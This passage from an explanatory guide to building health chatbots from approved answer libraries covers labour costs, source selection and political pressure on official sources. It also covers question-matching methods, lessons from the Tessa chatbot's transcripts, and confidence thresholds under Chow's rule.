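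One curator described spending a long time making answers readable, even though others would edit them later. Jennifer's calm, friendly voice was also hard to keep consistent across so many writers. One volunteer suggested using the language model GPT-3 to simplify answers, but thought people would have to check the results before adding them.

Most volunteers were active for the first three months, and then involvement fell. The pandemic continued, so fewer people had to keep replacing old answers. Volunteers suggested monthly video calls, a shared online space and more news about whether their work was helping anyone. These might have kept some people involved for longer, but a library that will be used for years needs someone whose job is to maintain it.

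### The labour behind 500 answers

The work for a library of 500 answers on fairly stable subjects might be divided as follows. The hours are assumptions, and a builder should replace them with measured times after the first 20 answers.

| Step | Who does it | Hours per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source and write a draft | Clinician | 3 |
| Check the draft against the source | Second clinician | 1 |
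| Put it into plain language | Editor | 1 |
| Check the edited text | Second clinician | 0.5 |
| Write alternative questions | Editor | 0.5 |
| Test | Tester | 0.5 |
| Record and release | Coordinator | 0.5 |

This comes to seven hours. If reviewers send back one answer in five and each of those takes another 2.5 hours of a clinician's time, the average rises to 7.5 hours, and the library takes

$$500 \times 7.5 = 3{,}750 \text{ hours}$$

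or two and a half years of full-time work at 1,500 hours a year. Clinicians would do 2,500 of those hours. At $100 an hour for clinicians and $50 for everyone else, the library costs $312,500, or $625 per answer, before anyone has paid for software.

The library also needs upkeep. Suppose a clinician spends an hour a year checking each answer, and one in five needs a rewrite that takes half as long as writing the original. That adds 875 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. In a fast-moving outbreak, the team might have to rewrite every answer every three months. Rewriting alone would then take 7,500 hours a year, twice the work of building the library. That makes it easier to understand why Jennifer's curators felt they couldn't keep up.

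Drafting takes the most time. If an official body lets the builder reuse its text, drafting each answer might take one hour instead of three, saving 1,000 hours in total. A language model could save a similar amount of time by writing first drafts, which can still become approved answers if an expert checks them before users see them. But a reviewer checking hundreds of fluent drafts may start to skim. In the earlier example, if the share of errors a reviewer catches fell from 80% to 60%, one review would leave ten bad answers instead of five. The builder can measure this share by planting a few errors in the drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

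### Choosing which authorities to trust

Jennifer's team took its first questions and answers from a short list of sources it considered reliable. These included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the World Health Organization, a University of Washington campus and the non-profit Federation of American Scientists.

*A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* is the best-known attempt to measure the benefit of a short list of sources. Asma Ben Abacha and Dina Demner-Fushman gathered 47,457 question-answer pairs from 12 websites of the US National Institutes of Health into a collection called MedQuAD. On medical questions from a 2017 contest, their question-matching software scored an average of 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 3, 29.8% higher than the best contest entry's 0.637. They concluded that relying on a restricted set of reliable sources can substantially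 improve answers.

The comparison supports this only in part, because their method of matching questions also differed from those of the contest entries, and either difference could account for the gain. The scores were also low, averaging 0.827, so no more than 41% of the answers can have scored 2 or better. Much of the text the software retrieved didn't answer the question, even though it came from some of the most respected medical websites.

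*Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer* (Boie, Glastetter and colleagues, 2025) describes a German chatbot that uses RAG, but builders of an approved library can choose sources the same way. The team considered documents from 12 German and Austrian organisations with an established role in cancer care and related fields. Two of the researchers identified drafts and expired documents, which the team left out. A senior breast cancer specialist and a patients' organisation commented on the selection. The final set had 13 documents, totalling 3,110 pages.

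In tests in April 2024, the specialist rated 91 of the chatbot's 104 answers as correct and 6 as potentially harmful. Those 6 contained recommendations that were outdated or didn't suit the context, even though the team had removed expired documents. The remaining documents included a nutrition guideline from 2015 and a patient guideline from December 2018. A guideline can therefore be out of date before its publisher marks it as expired, so the person who writes an answer should look for newer evidence as well as check the expiry date.

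Before adding a source, a builder should also find out who pays for it, which country's patients it was written for, and who has the power to change it. The last question is easy to forget when the source is a national health agency.

### When doctors and guidelines disagree

Two good sources can give different advice to the same person. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. The health service in England invites women for one every three years from about 50. The two bodies differ in how they weigh early detection against false alarms and unnecessary treatment. A chatbot that served both countries would need two approved answers and a way to find out where the user lives.

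Boie and colleagues attribute such differences between countries partly to regulation, reimbursement and cultural attitudes. Other differences have little to do with medical judgement but can still confuse or endanger people. Telling an American to call 999 is useless in an emergency, and a British reader may not know that acetaminophen is paracetamol.

For the same reason, translation isn't enough to make a library usable in another country. It may be enough for a second language within the same country, but somebody has to approve the translated text because it is new. If each answer takes an hour to translate, half an hour for a bilingual clinician to check, and another hour for new question wordings and tests, a second language adds 1,250 hours of work for the 500-answer library, a third of what the original took.

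Doctors on the same panel will disagree as well. Having reviewers write down their views before discussing them helps prevent the most senior person from settling the matter by speaking first. If they still disagree, the panel can follow an agreed guideline, or write an answer that explains the disagreement and what the choice depends on. It shouldn't choose a midpoint. If one group of experts would start screening at age 40 and another at 50, recommending 45 would follow neither group's reasoning. If the right choice depends on details the chatbot won't have, the panel should probably exclude the question.

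### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency had written on the old page that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", as HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) reports. On the new page, it called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism.

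The CDC is part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long campaigned against vaccines. In a statement quoted by CBS News, HHS communications director Andrew Nixon called the change "a common-sense update" in line with the department's commitment to transparency. He also said health agencies had ignored or dismissed some research into possible biological mechanisms.

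*Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* notes that many rigorous studies have looked for a link and found none. The website's new wording sets a standard that no medicine could meet, because studies can show that a risk is very small but not that it is zero. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With 3 million people, the limit drops to about 1 in a million, but it never reaches zero. A reviewer who added a warning whenever a risk was "not ruled out" would have to add one to every medicine in the library.

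Four days later, Larson (2025), who has a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, sent the government a formal complaint demanding that it remove the page. KFF Health News reports that leading autism organisations condemned the change, and that Senator Bill Cassidy wrote that childhood vaccines "will not cause autism". Researchers interviewed for *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* had begun to distrust the agency's website more generally.

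How a change like this affects a chatbot's answers depends on its design. Suppose its builders had trusted the CDC and a parent asked whether vaccines cause autism. If the chatbot summarised the current CDC page, the parent would get the new claim, correctly cited. If it drew on a library of stored answers, it would still give the old answer, which was right. But if that answer linked to the CDC as evidence, as Jennifer's rules would have encouraged, the parent could follow the link and find that the CDC contradicted the chatbot.

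Automatic updating would have replaced a sound answer with a misleading one. Never updating would be worse in the long run, because most changes to official advice are improvements. The alert that Jennifer's volunteer wanted is a sensible compromise, as long as it goes to a reviewer who decides whether and how to change the answer.

Jennifer's rule about presenting both sides also needs care here. It made sense for airborne spread in early 2020, when the evidence was unclear, but applying it to vaccines and autism would make a well-studied question seem open.

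Pressure on official sources has continued. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that President Trump issued an order on childhood vaccines, which he publicly blamed for a rise in autism. Kennedy's own research had not yet found evidence of a link.

### America.gov and official answers

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about government, on 29 September 2026, and its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes it as basing its answers on official government sources, so it seems closer to RAG than to a library of approved answers. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

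Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. It got some things right and others wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Official sources had not made it reliable. On autism, they probably could not have, because a chatbot that faithfully followed the current CDC page would repeat the page's error.

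The site's answers to other questions show that official sources can be inconsistent. According to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story, the chatbot correctly attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions, an idea Trump has called a hoax. It also answered that official sources showed no fraud that changed the result of the 2020 election. Agencies had published these facts, and nobody had replaced them. The quality of an official answer can therefore depend on which pages the current leadership has changed so far.

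While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site's answers began to change. When the reporters asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer political questions. It gave the same reply to questions about Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions.

An approved library is also vulnerable to this kind of interference. Anyone who can edit it can delete an answer or exclude a subject, and users will see only an ordinary fallback. An editor could quickly exclude vaccines as a "political" subject, for example. The builder can guard against this by keeping a public record of every removal and exclusion, with the name of the person who made it and the reason. Removing an answer should also require a second person's approval, as adding one does.

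### Sponsors and publishers

Drug companies, like governments, have an interest in what a health chatbot tells people. The affiliations in Boie and colleagues' study include Pfizer, which sells breast cancer drugs. The team instructed the language model to advise clearly against treatments without good evidence, but also not to mention severe complications unless the patient clearly indicated them. Leaving them out can be kind, because a list of rare, severe complications can frighten someone who asked about a mild side effect. Nothing in the study suggests that Pfizer wanted to hide risks. But a company that sells the drugs benefits from the instruction, so somebody without a stake in the company should decide how much patients hear about complications.

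The patients' organisation that supplied the questions received a modest payment, which the company must disclose under its industry code. Disclosure lets readers look for bias, but bias may be hard to find in an answer library. Every answer could be accurate, even if 20 describe the sponsor's drug and only one describes its competitors. Reviewers who check answers one at a time won't notice this imbalance, so someone has to review the whole list of questions, and the sponsor shouldn't choose what goes on it.

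Publishers control much of the best medical writing. Even the public release of MedQuAD, a collection drawn from government websites, leaves out the answers from three sets of MedlinePlus pages because of copyright. A chatbot builder will usually need permission to copy a charity's or publisher's page word for word.

AI companies have begun to pay for well-edited medical content. In 2025 OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, signed agreements with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, and Microsoft licensed consumer health articles from Harvard Health Publishing for its assistant Copilot. But users who see a famous publisher's name beside an answer may wrongly think the publisher approved it.

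A team that wants to show licensed text verbatim should check that the contract lets it shorten the text, translate it and correct errors without waiting for the publisher. It should also check what happens when the licence ends. If 300 of the 500 answers came from one publisher, replacing them at 7.5 hours each would take 2,250 hours, which would give the publisher bargaining power at renewal. A team that has paid for one publisher's library also has a reason to use it even where a free guideline is better.

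### Official sources or an independent panel

Builders have good reason to use official sources by default. A small team can't review all the research on breast cancer or vaccines, but national bodies employ people to do so and often publish their methods. Official advice is also more likely to agree with what users hear from their own doctors, and it is often free to reuse. A rule to follow it also limits the builders' freedom to pick their own experts, which matters because any group, including one that campaigns against vaccines, can assemble a few doctors who share its opinions and call them an independent panel.

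The CDC page shows what goes wrong when that rule allows no exceptions. An independent panel can reject a bad change, compare advice from several countries, and write answers on subjects that official bodies don't cover. It costs more, and it has to justify its decisions itself rather than cite a government agency.

A panel's independence also depends on how its members are appointed. The US Preventive Services Task Force is an expert panel, and HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026) records that Kennedy named eight new members in September 2026. A builder who had chosen the task force because it was a panel and not a government agency would still be relying on a cabinet secretary's appointments, though the new members may judge evidence as well as the old ones did.

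Most libraries would probably do best to start from official text and let a small panel depart from it. The panel should have to publish its reasons and cite at least two other authorities, ideally from different countries, so that it can't easily replace good advice with its members' preferences. Members need fixed terms and public declarations of their interests, and whoever funds the chatbot shouldn't be able to dismiss them over an answer. Five members who each spend two hours a month on disputed answers would add 120 hours a year to the 875 already needed for upkeep.

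On vaccines and autism, such a panel could keep the answer that there is no link and cite the studies directly, along with health agencies in other countries. It should also add a sentence saying that the CDC changed its page in November 2025 and explaining why the panel disagrees. Otherwise, a parent who checks the CDC's website might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is out of date.

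## Matching a question to the right answer

Once experts have approved an answer, software decides who sees it, and a bad decision can undo their work. Suppose a parent types "my baby is 6 weeks old and has a fever what should i do". A temperature of 38°C or more in a baby under three months needs urgent medical attention, because a serious infection at that age may cause few other signs. For a three-year-old who is drinking and playing, parents can usually manage a fever at home. Suppose the library has an approved answer for each case:

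| Stored question | What the approved answer advises |
|---|---|
| A. My child has a fever. What should I do? | Give fluids, keep the child comfortable and watch for signs of serious illness |
| B. Does a newborn with a high temperature need a doctor? | Yes, get medical help now |

Both answers are sound, but answer A could delay this baby's treatment. Which one the parent sees depends on how the software compares messages with stored questions.

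### Keyword rules and intent classifiers

A keyword rule tells the chatbot, for example, to show answer A if the message contains "fever" and either "child" or "baby". It runs instantly on any computer, costs almost nothing, and lets anyone see why the chatbot chose an answer. But its author has to predict how people will write. A parent who types "she's burning up" gets the fallback, and the parent of the six-week-old gets answer A because the message contains "baby" and "fever". The builder could add a rule that shows answer B for "weeks old", but then a parent who writes "my 4 year old has a fever and his sister is 3 weeks old" gets the advice for the wrong child. Xiao and colleagues describe rule-based systems as reliable but say they take a lot of work to extend, because someone has to define every question in advance.

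An intent classifier learns from examples instead. The builders collect many wordings of each question and train a model to sort them into the right intents. Rosa's builders ended up with about 16 wordings for each answer. Training and running a small classifier takes little computing power, so most of the work is writing and sorting the examples. The builders also have to retrain the classifier whenever they add an intent.

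A typical classifier gives every intent a probability for each new message, and the probabilities add up to 1. This can make a poor match look certain. If the library had no intent for fever in newborns, the classifier might give "fever in a child" a probability of 0.93 because the other intents are about rashes and coughs. Builders can add a "none of these" intent, but it needs example questions, and they can't anticipate everything users will ask. New groups of users make the problem worse, as Rosa's higher mismatch rate among cancer patients suggests.

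### Comparing sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a model computes from a text. Training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the software can measure how alike two texts are by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, write as

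$$\text{sim}(q,x) = \frac{v_q \cdot v_x}{\|v_q\|\,\|v_x\|}$$

Here $v_q$ is the embedding of the user's message and $v_x$ is that of a stored question. The software calculates the numerator by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results. If we picture the embeddings as arrows, the denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

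A builder can start with a ready-made embedding model and one wording of each question. The software computes and stores the questions' embeddings once, so each new message needs only one new embedding and some quick arithmetic, even with a library of thousands of answers.

Real embeddings have no column labelled "fever", but a toy version with four labelled numbers can show how they go wrong:

| Text | Fever | Child | Asks what to do | Under three months |
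|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's message | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stored question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored question B | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The scores are

$$\text{sim}(\text{message}, A) = \frac{1+1+1+0}{\sqrt{3.25}\,\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.96$$

$$\text{sim}(\text{message}, B) = \frac{1+1+0.3+0.25}{\sqrt{3.25}\,\sqrt{2.34}} \approx 0.92$$

The chatbot shows answer A because the closer match between the parent's wording and question A outweighs the baby's age. A higher confidence threshold wouldn't help, because answer A has the higher score and would pass any threshold that answer B passes.

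If the embedding gave age four times as much weight, with a 2 in place of each 0.5, question B would score 0.96 and question A 0.65. But general-purpose embeddings aren't specifically trained to do this. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), a paper on comparing radiology reports, notes that the broad training of such embeddings doesn't specify how much a difference in side, severity or measurement matters clinically.

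Matching software is particularly weak at handling numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", a model should score an investor with a 20% stake above one with 5%. On average the models chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fever question needs the same kind of comparison, because the software has to recognise that six weeks is under three months. The paper also gives a medical example, in which notes recording blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 are nearly identical in wording but describe very different risks.

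Negation can also cause false matches. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that the embeddings of "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" can be highly similar, even though the study used an embedding model with medical training.

The best recent measurements of how often matching by similarity produces the wrong answer come from outside medicine. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) studied systems that save money by reusing a language model's old answer when a new question looks similar. They tested one on 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches. With a loose similarity threshold of 0.80, it gave a wrong answer to 11.4% of the prompts and 34.3% of the searches. At 0.99 it answered far fewer, and about 7% and 13% of those answers were still wrong. The true error rates are probably lower,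 because a human check found that the right and wrong labels were unreliable for very similar questions. Even so, a similarity score close to 1 is weak evidence that an answer fits.

### A second model that reads both texts

An embedding model turns the message and the stored question into numbers separately, so it can't compare their details directly. A cross-encoder takes both texts at once and scores how well they match. It can learn that "6 weeks" in one text conflicts with "my three-year-old" in the other.

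The disadvantage is that the software can't compute the scores in advance and has to run the model again for every pair of texts. In Xin and Abouelseoud's measurements, a small cross-encoder typically took 17.5 milliseconds per pair on a modest server. At that speed, checking 500 stored questions one after another would take almost nine seconds. Builders therefore usually use embeddings to pick perhaps ten candidates and run the cross-encoder only on those, which takes under a fifth of a second. If the right answer isn't among the ten, the cross-encoder can't select it.

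An early medical version dates from the first months of the pandemic. For *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions* (McCreery, Katariya and colleagues, 2020), doctors took 1,524 questions that patients had asked online and wrote two new ones for each. One kept the meaning but changed the wording, while the other used similar keywords but made the original answer wrong or irrelevant. Counting shared words would be a misleading way to judge whether the questions in the resulting 3,048 pairs matched. The paper's example of a dangerous near miss is a pair of questions about building immunity against coronavirus, one about whether vitamin D3 is safe and the other about whether hydroxychloroquine is.

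After training on these pairs, a standard language model of the time judged 78.5% of the test pairs correctly. With extra training on medical questions and their answers, it reached 84.5%. Extra training on general question pairs from Quora hardly helped, so the model apparently needed medical knowledge more than practice at comparing questions. A second doctor agreed with the first doctor's labels on only 87.6% of the test pairs. Since doctors disagree about some pairs, no software can agree with all of them.

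McCreery and colleagues also ran a live service that matched users' questions to a few hundred published COVID-19 answers. The word "COVID" was not in the model's training data and led to odd results, so the software replaced "COVID" with "disease" before matching. The team added a keyword filter that rejected a match unless the user's question and the published question shared some important words. The filter also rejected some good matches, which the team accepted because users could chat with a medical professional for free.

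Since then, ready-made cross-encoders have become easy to get, but adding one doesn't reliably improve matching. On Xin and Abouelseoud's chatbot prompts, a ready-made model let the system answer 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more requests at the same error rate. On web searches, it did worse than a plain similarity threshold at five of six settings and no better at the sixth. After the researchers trained it on labelled near misses from each dataset, it beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings across three datasets. The best gains ranged from 0.9 to 6.9 points, while a perfect checker would have gained up to 21 points on the prompts and 28 on the searches.

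For a medical chatbot, labelling would be the expensive part. In one test, 4,000 labelled pairs were enough for a clear improvement on two of the three datasets. At a minute per pair, a clinician would need about 67 hours to label that many. The labels don't have to be perfect, since training still helped when researchers flipped up to about 30% of them at random. McCreery's doctors disagreed on only 12.4% of pairs, but such disagreements aren't random and could teach the model a consistent mistake. Training can also go out of date, and it made results worse on customer-support messages spanning several years.

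### A language model that may only return a number

A general language model can also choose the answer. The software gives it the user's message and a numbered list of candidates, and tells it to return one number, or 0 if none fits. If the model returns anything else, the software shows the fallback. Users never see text that the model wrote, so the chatbot still can't invent a dose.

This method needs no labelled examples. A good model should recognise that a six-week-old is a newborn and return the number of answer B. If the library had no answer B, the model ought to return 0, but it might return the number of answer A as the closest available. Listing each answer's limits beside it, such as "only for children over three months", makes this less likely. A language model also costs more and responds more slowly than the other methods, and if it runs on another company's computers, people's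 health messages go to that company.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, tested a similar method. Their program, TriageMD, matches a patient's opening statement to one of 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association guide, which then lead to advice such as seeing a doctor. Cosine similarity picks ten candidates, and a language model chooses one of them or reports that none is suitable. These are the average results for opening statements written by four other language models:

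| Method | Right flowchart |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 78.4% |
| Cosine similarity alone | 82.1% |
| Cosine similarity, then language model | 84.7% |
| Right flowchart among the three most similar | 95.3% |

Adding the language model to cosine similarity improved results by only 2.6 points. The team chose GPT-4o mini because it was cheap, and today's models would probably do better. But models wrote the patients' statements, and the full method's accuracy ranged from 80% to 91% depending on which model wrote them. Vaguer statements were apparently harder to match, and real patients can be vaguer still.

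TriageMD first asks for the patient's age and sex, which should prevent the error in the fever example, but it adds these facts to the text used for matching, where they can get too much or too little weight. The program matched a five-year-old with a sore shoulder to the flowchart for limping in children, and a 75-year-old who felt generally unwell to the one for confusion in older people. In 31% to 46% of the errors, the patient's age or sex led to the wrong match, again depending on which model had written the statements.

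Deciding whether one answer fits may be easier than choosing among ten. Singh and colleagues at Apple gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 borderline pairs of general questions, along with the stored answer, and had it approve or reject each match. They told it to check names, places, times and quantities. It agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 pairs, but with a sample that small, the true disagreement rate could still be around 5%.

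Singh and colleagues have the language model check borderline matches after the user has gone, so the check doesn't slow down replies. The system can then use the approved wordings to answer later users. A medical team could do the same but have a clinician confirm each new wording before the chatbot uses it. The first parent to use an unusual wording would still get the fallback, but nobody would get an answer on the model's judgement alone.

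### Getting the missing fact from the user

Better software can't use a fact the user never typed. Draelos and colleagues list nine questions that all four chatbots they tested answered badly. One of them, "How do I get rid of my child's phlegm cough?", leaves out the child's age.

The most dependable remedy is a required field, a fact the chatbot must have before it can show a given answer. The writer has already noted who each answer is for, so the builder can store this as an age range. When a message is about a child's fever, the chatbot asks the child's age and offers buttons such as "under 3 months" and "3 months or older". The software then removes every answer for a different age before it compares any scores. This rules out answer A, so the parent sees answer B even though its score was lower. Unlike TriageMD, this chatbot can't weigh the baby's age against the wording of the message.

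*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes fixed checks of this kind in a system for business questions, where two financial quarters are as easy to confuse as two ages. After the similarity search, the system checks that details such as the time period and region agree. In a test of 200 questions, it made no wrong matches and found 47 of the 54 valid ones. Similarity alone would have accepted a wrong match for all 146 questions that had no valid one. These were evidently hard cases, so the difference would be smaller with everyday questions, but missing seven valid matches seems acceptable if it prevents wrong ones.

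Some people leave when a chatbot requires them to answer a question. Suppose 1,000 parents write about a child's fever, 50 of them have a baby under three months, and half of those 50 don't give the age. Even perfect matching software would send answer A to those 25. If the chatbot asks every parent for the age and 2% tap the wrong button, only one of the 50 gets answer A. If 3% of all parents give up at the question, 30 get no answer, including one or two with a young baby. Requiring the age is clearly worthwhile for fever, but a required field probably isn't for a question about cleaning an inhaler.

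A builder can limit the loss by asking only when the answer would change the advice the chatbot shows. In the toy example, questions A and B score within 0.04 of each other and differ mainly in the child's age, so the chatbot should ask about age. An expert has to approve these clarifying questions too, since users will see them. A parent who reads "Is your baby floppy or hard to wake?" may conclude that a baby who is neither must be fine.

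The chatbot can also ask the user to confirm the match. When Jennifer, the COVID-19 chatbot, had no confident match, it showed a list of similar stored questions for the user to choose from. TriageMD's results suggest that three choices would include the right one about 95% of the time, so the list still needs a "none of these" option. Confirmation also depends on how the builder words the stored questions. The parent of a two-month-old with a fever will accept "My child has a fever. What should I do?" even if the stored answer is only for older children. The builder can prevent this by putting the age in the question, as in "What should I do about a fever in a child over three months?", so that the parent has a reason to say no.

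Users can only choose between questions they understand. One of TriageMD's artificial patients had hard lumps all over his body, which could fit either "Raised spots and lumps" or "Swellings under the skin". A real patient might not know which to pick. In such a case, the chatbot should ask about something the person can see or feel.

Some parents will still get the wrong answer, so answer A should begin by telling anyone with a baby under three months to get medical help now. In the harm formula, this greatly lowers *h_m*, the harm from each mismatch, but leaves the mismatch share *m* unchanged. The warning takes one sentence and works with any matching method.

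### Tessa's approved replies

The transcripts of Tessa, the chatbot for preventing eating disorders, show how approved text worked with real users. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent it 52,129 comments. The program was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but didn't have one. Only 210 of the users came through a screening survey that checked for this, and the other 2,199 came from social media. Tessa asked most of the questions and users typed their replies, so either the software had to find a stored response that suited each reply, or the script had to contain one that suited everybody.

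Chan and colleagues found many replies that suited some users and could harm others. Tessa gave the same praise to the user who had felt best when underweight and to someone who had never felt good about herself. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one person typed "Don't eat" and Tessa replied, "Take a moment to pat yourself on the back". Another wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The research team had approved every word of these replies, and the harm came from giving them to users they didn't suit.

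Other failures came from keywords. Asked how to avoid negative talk about bodies, one user wrote that such conversations were "only hurting myself". The phrase set off the crisis module, and Tessa asked about recent thoughts of suicide. The user said there were none, but the conversation looped for ten more lines until the user typed "I broke the bot" and left for good. The crisis module activated nine times during the study. Another user suggested that she could "change the subject", and Tessa took this as a request to stop the exercise. Tessa also misjudged tone. It answered "Great!" when a user turned down a challenge with "No, sorry", because it had classed the reply as positive.

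Seven members of the team read the transcripts every month from December 2019 and discussed the worst exchanges in meetings. They made several kinds of repair:

- **Praise:** With blander praise, the person who typed "Don't eat" would now get "Thanks for taking the time to think about this".
- **Tone:** With replies that varied by tone, someone who couldn't name a good quality would now read that this can be difficult, with a suggestion to think of what a friend might say.
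- **Keywords:** They switched off the keywords that had nothing to do with the program, such as "change the subject". They kept the crisis module despite its false alarms, because it might catch a real emergency.
- **Prompts and questions:** They changed vague prompts such as "think about" to "please share with me", so that people knew to type an answer. If Tessa couldn't answer a user's question, it now admitted this and returned to the script.

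From 10 March 2020, after many of these changes, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors, none of which it thought had harmed the user's experience. This is encouraging, because the repairs took fairly little effort. The team spent at most 60 hours reading over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings.

However, the reviewers spent 60 hours on more than 150,000 lines, which is less than a second and a half per line, so they could easily have missed things. They had no written standard for what counted as an error, and nobody measured whether two reviewers would flag the same exchanges. The people who repaired the chatbot also judged the repaired version. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether users noticed an improvement or whether the program worked better afterwards. The new reply to "Don't eat" no longer praises the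 plan, but it only thanks the user, which isn't enough for someone who has just told an eating disorder program that she intends to stop eating.

After Tessa was withdrawn, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argued in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that the chatbot was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of comments. They cite its inappropriate replies as evidence, but these don't prove the claim, because a script that sends "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" after every comment would make the same mistake without AI. Sharp and colleagues are right, though, that builders need to know exactly how their software chooses each reply, and that an upgrade can invalidate earlier test results. A team that buys its matching software should ask the vendor for notice of every change.

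## Declining to answer and sending people to human help

Matching software always finds a best match, even when the library doesn't cover the question. The confidence threshold keeps the chatbot from showing weak matches. Whoever sets it chooses how to balance wrong answers against unanswered questions.

### Coverage and risk

Suppose a builder tests a chatbot on the same 1,000 questions with three different thresholds:

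| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Declined | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| Middle | 750 | 30 | 250 | 4% |
| High | 500 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

Researchers call the last column the risk. Plotting it against coverage at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes how to draw one for software that classifies cervical smears by keeping the most confident predictions, referring the rest, and counting the errors among those kept. If the scores separate right matches from wrong ones well, the risk stays low until coverage is high. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat, and a stricter threshold reduces the number of answers without lowering the risk.

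Changing the threshold only trades coverage against errors. To reduce errors at the same coverage, the builder needs a better way to choose what to show. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a RAG system that accepts or withholds individual claims. On development data, a plain threshold kept 98.7% of the important claims, and 4.2% of the claims it kept lacked support. A fuller selection method kept 96.2% of the important claims, and 1.0% of the claims it kept lacked support.

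### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost $C_w$, declining cost $C_d$ and a right answer cost nothing. If the best match has a probability *q* of being right, showing it has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_w$. That is less than the cost of declining only when

$$q > 1 - \frac{C_d}{C_w}$$

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. It is the earlier condition for answering a doubtful question, with the harm from a correct match set to zero. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining counts as 0.2 times as bad as an error, so the software should answer whenever *q* is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

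The total penalty for each of the three thresholds in the table is the number of wrong answers times the penalty for each, plus the number of refusals. If a wrong answer is penalized five times as heavily as a refusal, the low threshold's total is 90 × 5 + 100 = 550.

| Threshold | Total if a wrong answer costs 5 refusals | Total if it costs 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 550 | 1,900 |
| Middle | 400 | 850 |
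| High | 525 | 600 |

The best threshold moves from middle to high as the cost ratio rises from 5 to 20. Raising the threshold from low to middle makes the chatbot decline another 150 questions, 60 of which (40%) it would have answered wrongly. Declining them is worthwhile at a ratio of 5, because under Chow's rule the chatbot should then decline any question it has more than a 20% chance of getting wrong. Raising the threshold from middle to high makes it decline another 250, of which it would have answered only 25 (10%) wrongly. Those are worth answering at a ratio of 5, but not at 20, where the limit falls to 5%. Of the three thresholds, the middle one is best whenever the ratio is between 2.5 and 10.

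A panel of clinicians may not want to say how many refusals are as bad as one wrong answer. It can instead fix the highest acceptable risk and answer as many questions as possible, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and make the risk as small as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which is to answer when the expected harm is below some cut-off. Either choice still implies a moral judgement about how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. If the panel chooses the middle threshold because 4% seems an acceptable risk, it is acting as if a wrong answer were between 2.5 and 10 times as bad as a refusal.

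The ratio also differs from question to question. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, explains that separate thresholds give finer control but take more data to set. With 500 answers and 20 labelled messages for each, a builder would need 10,000 messages. It is more realistic to group the answers into three or four bands of harm, each with its own threshold.

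### Turning scores into probabilities

Chow's rule requires a probability, but matching software produces a score. A cosine similarity of 0.96 doesn't mean the match has a 96% chance of being right. In the fever example, the match with that score was wrong. Scores are calibrated if they agree with how often the software is right. For example, about 80% of matches with a calibrated score of 0.8 are correct.

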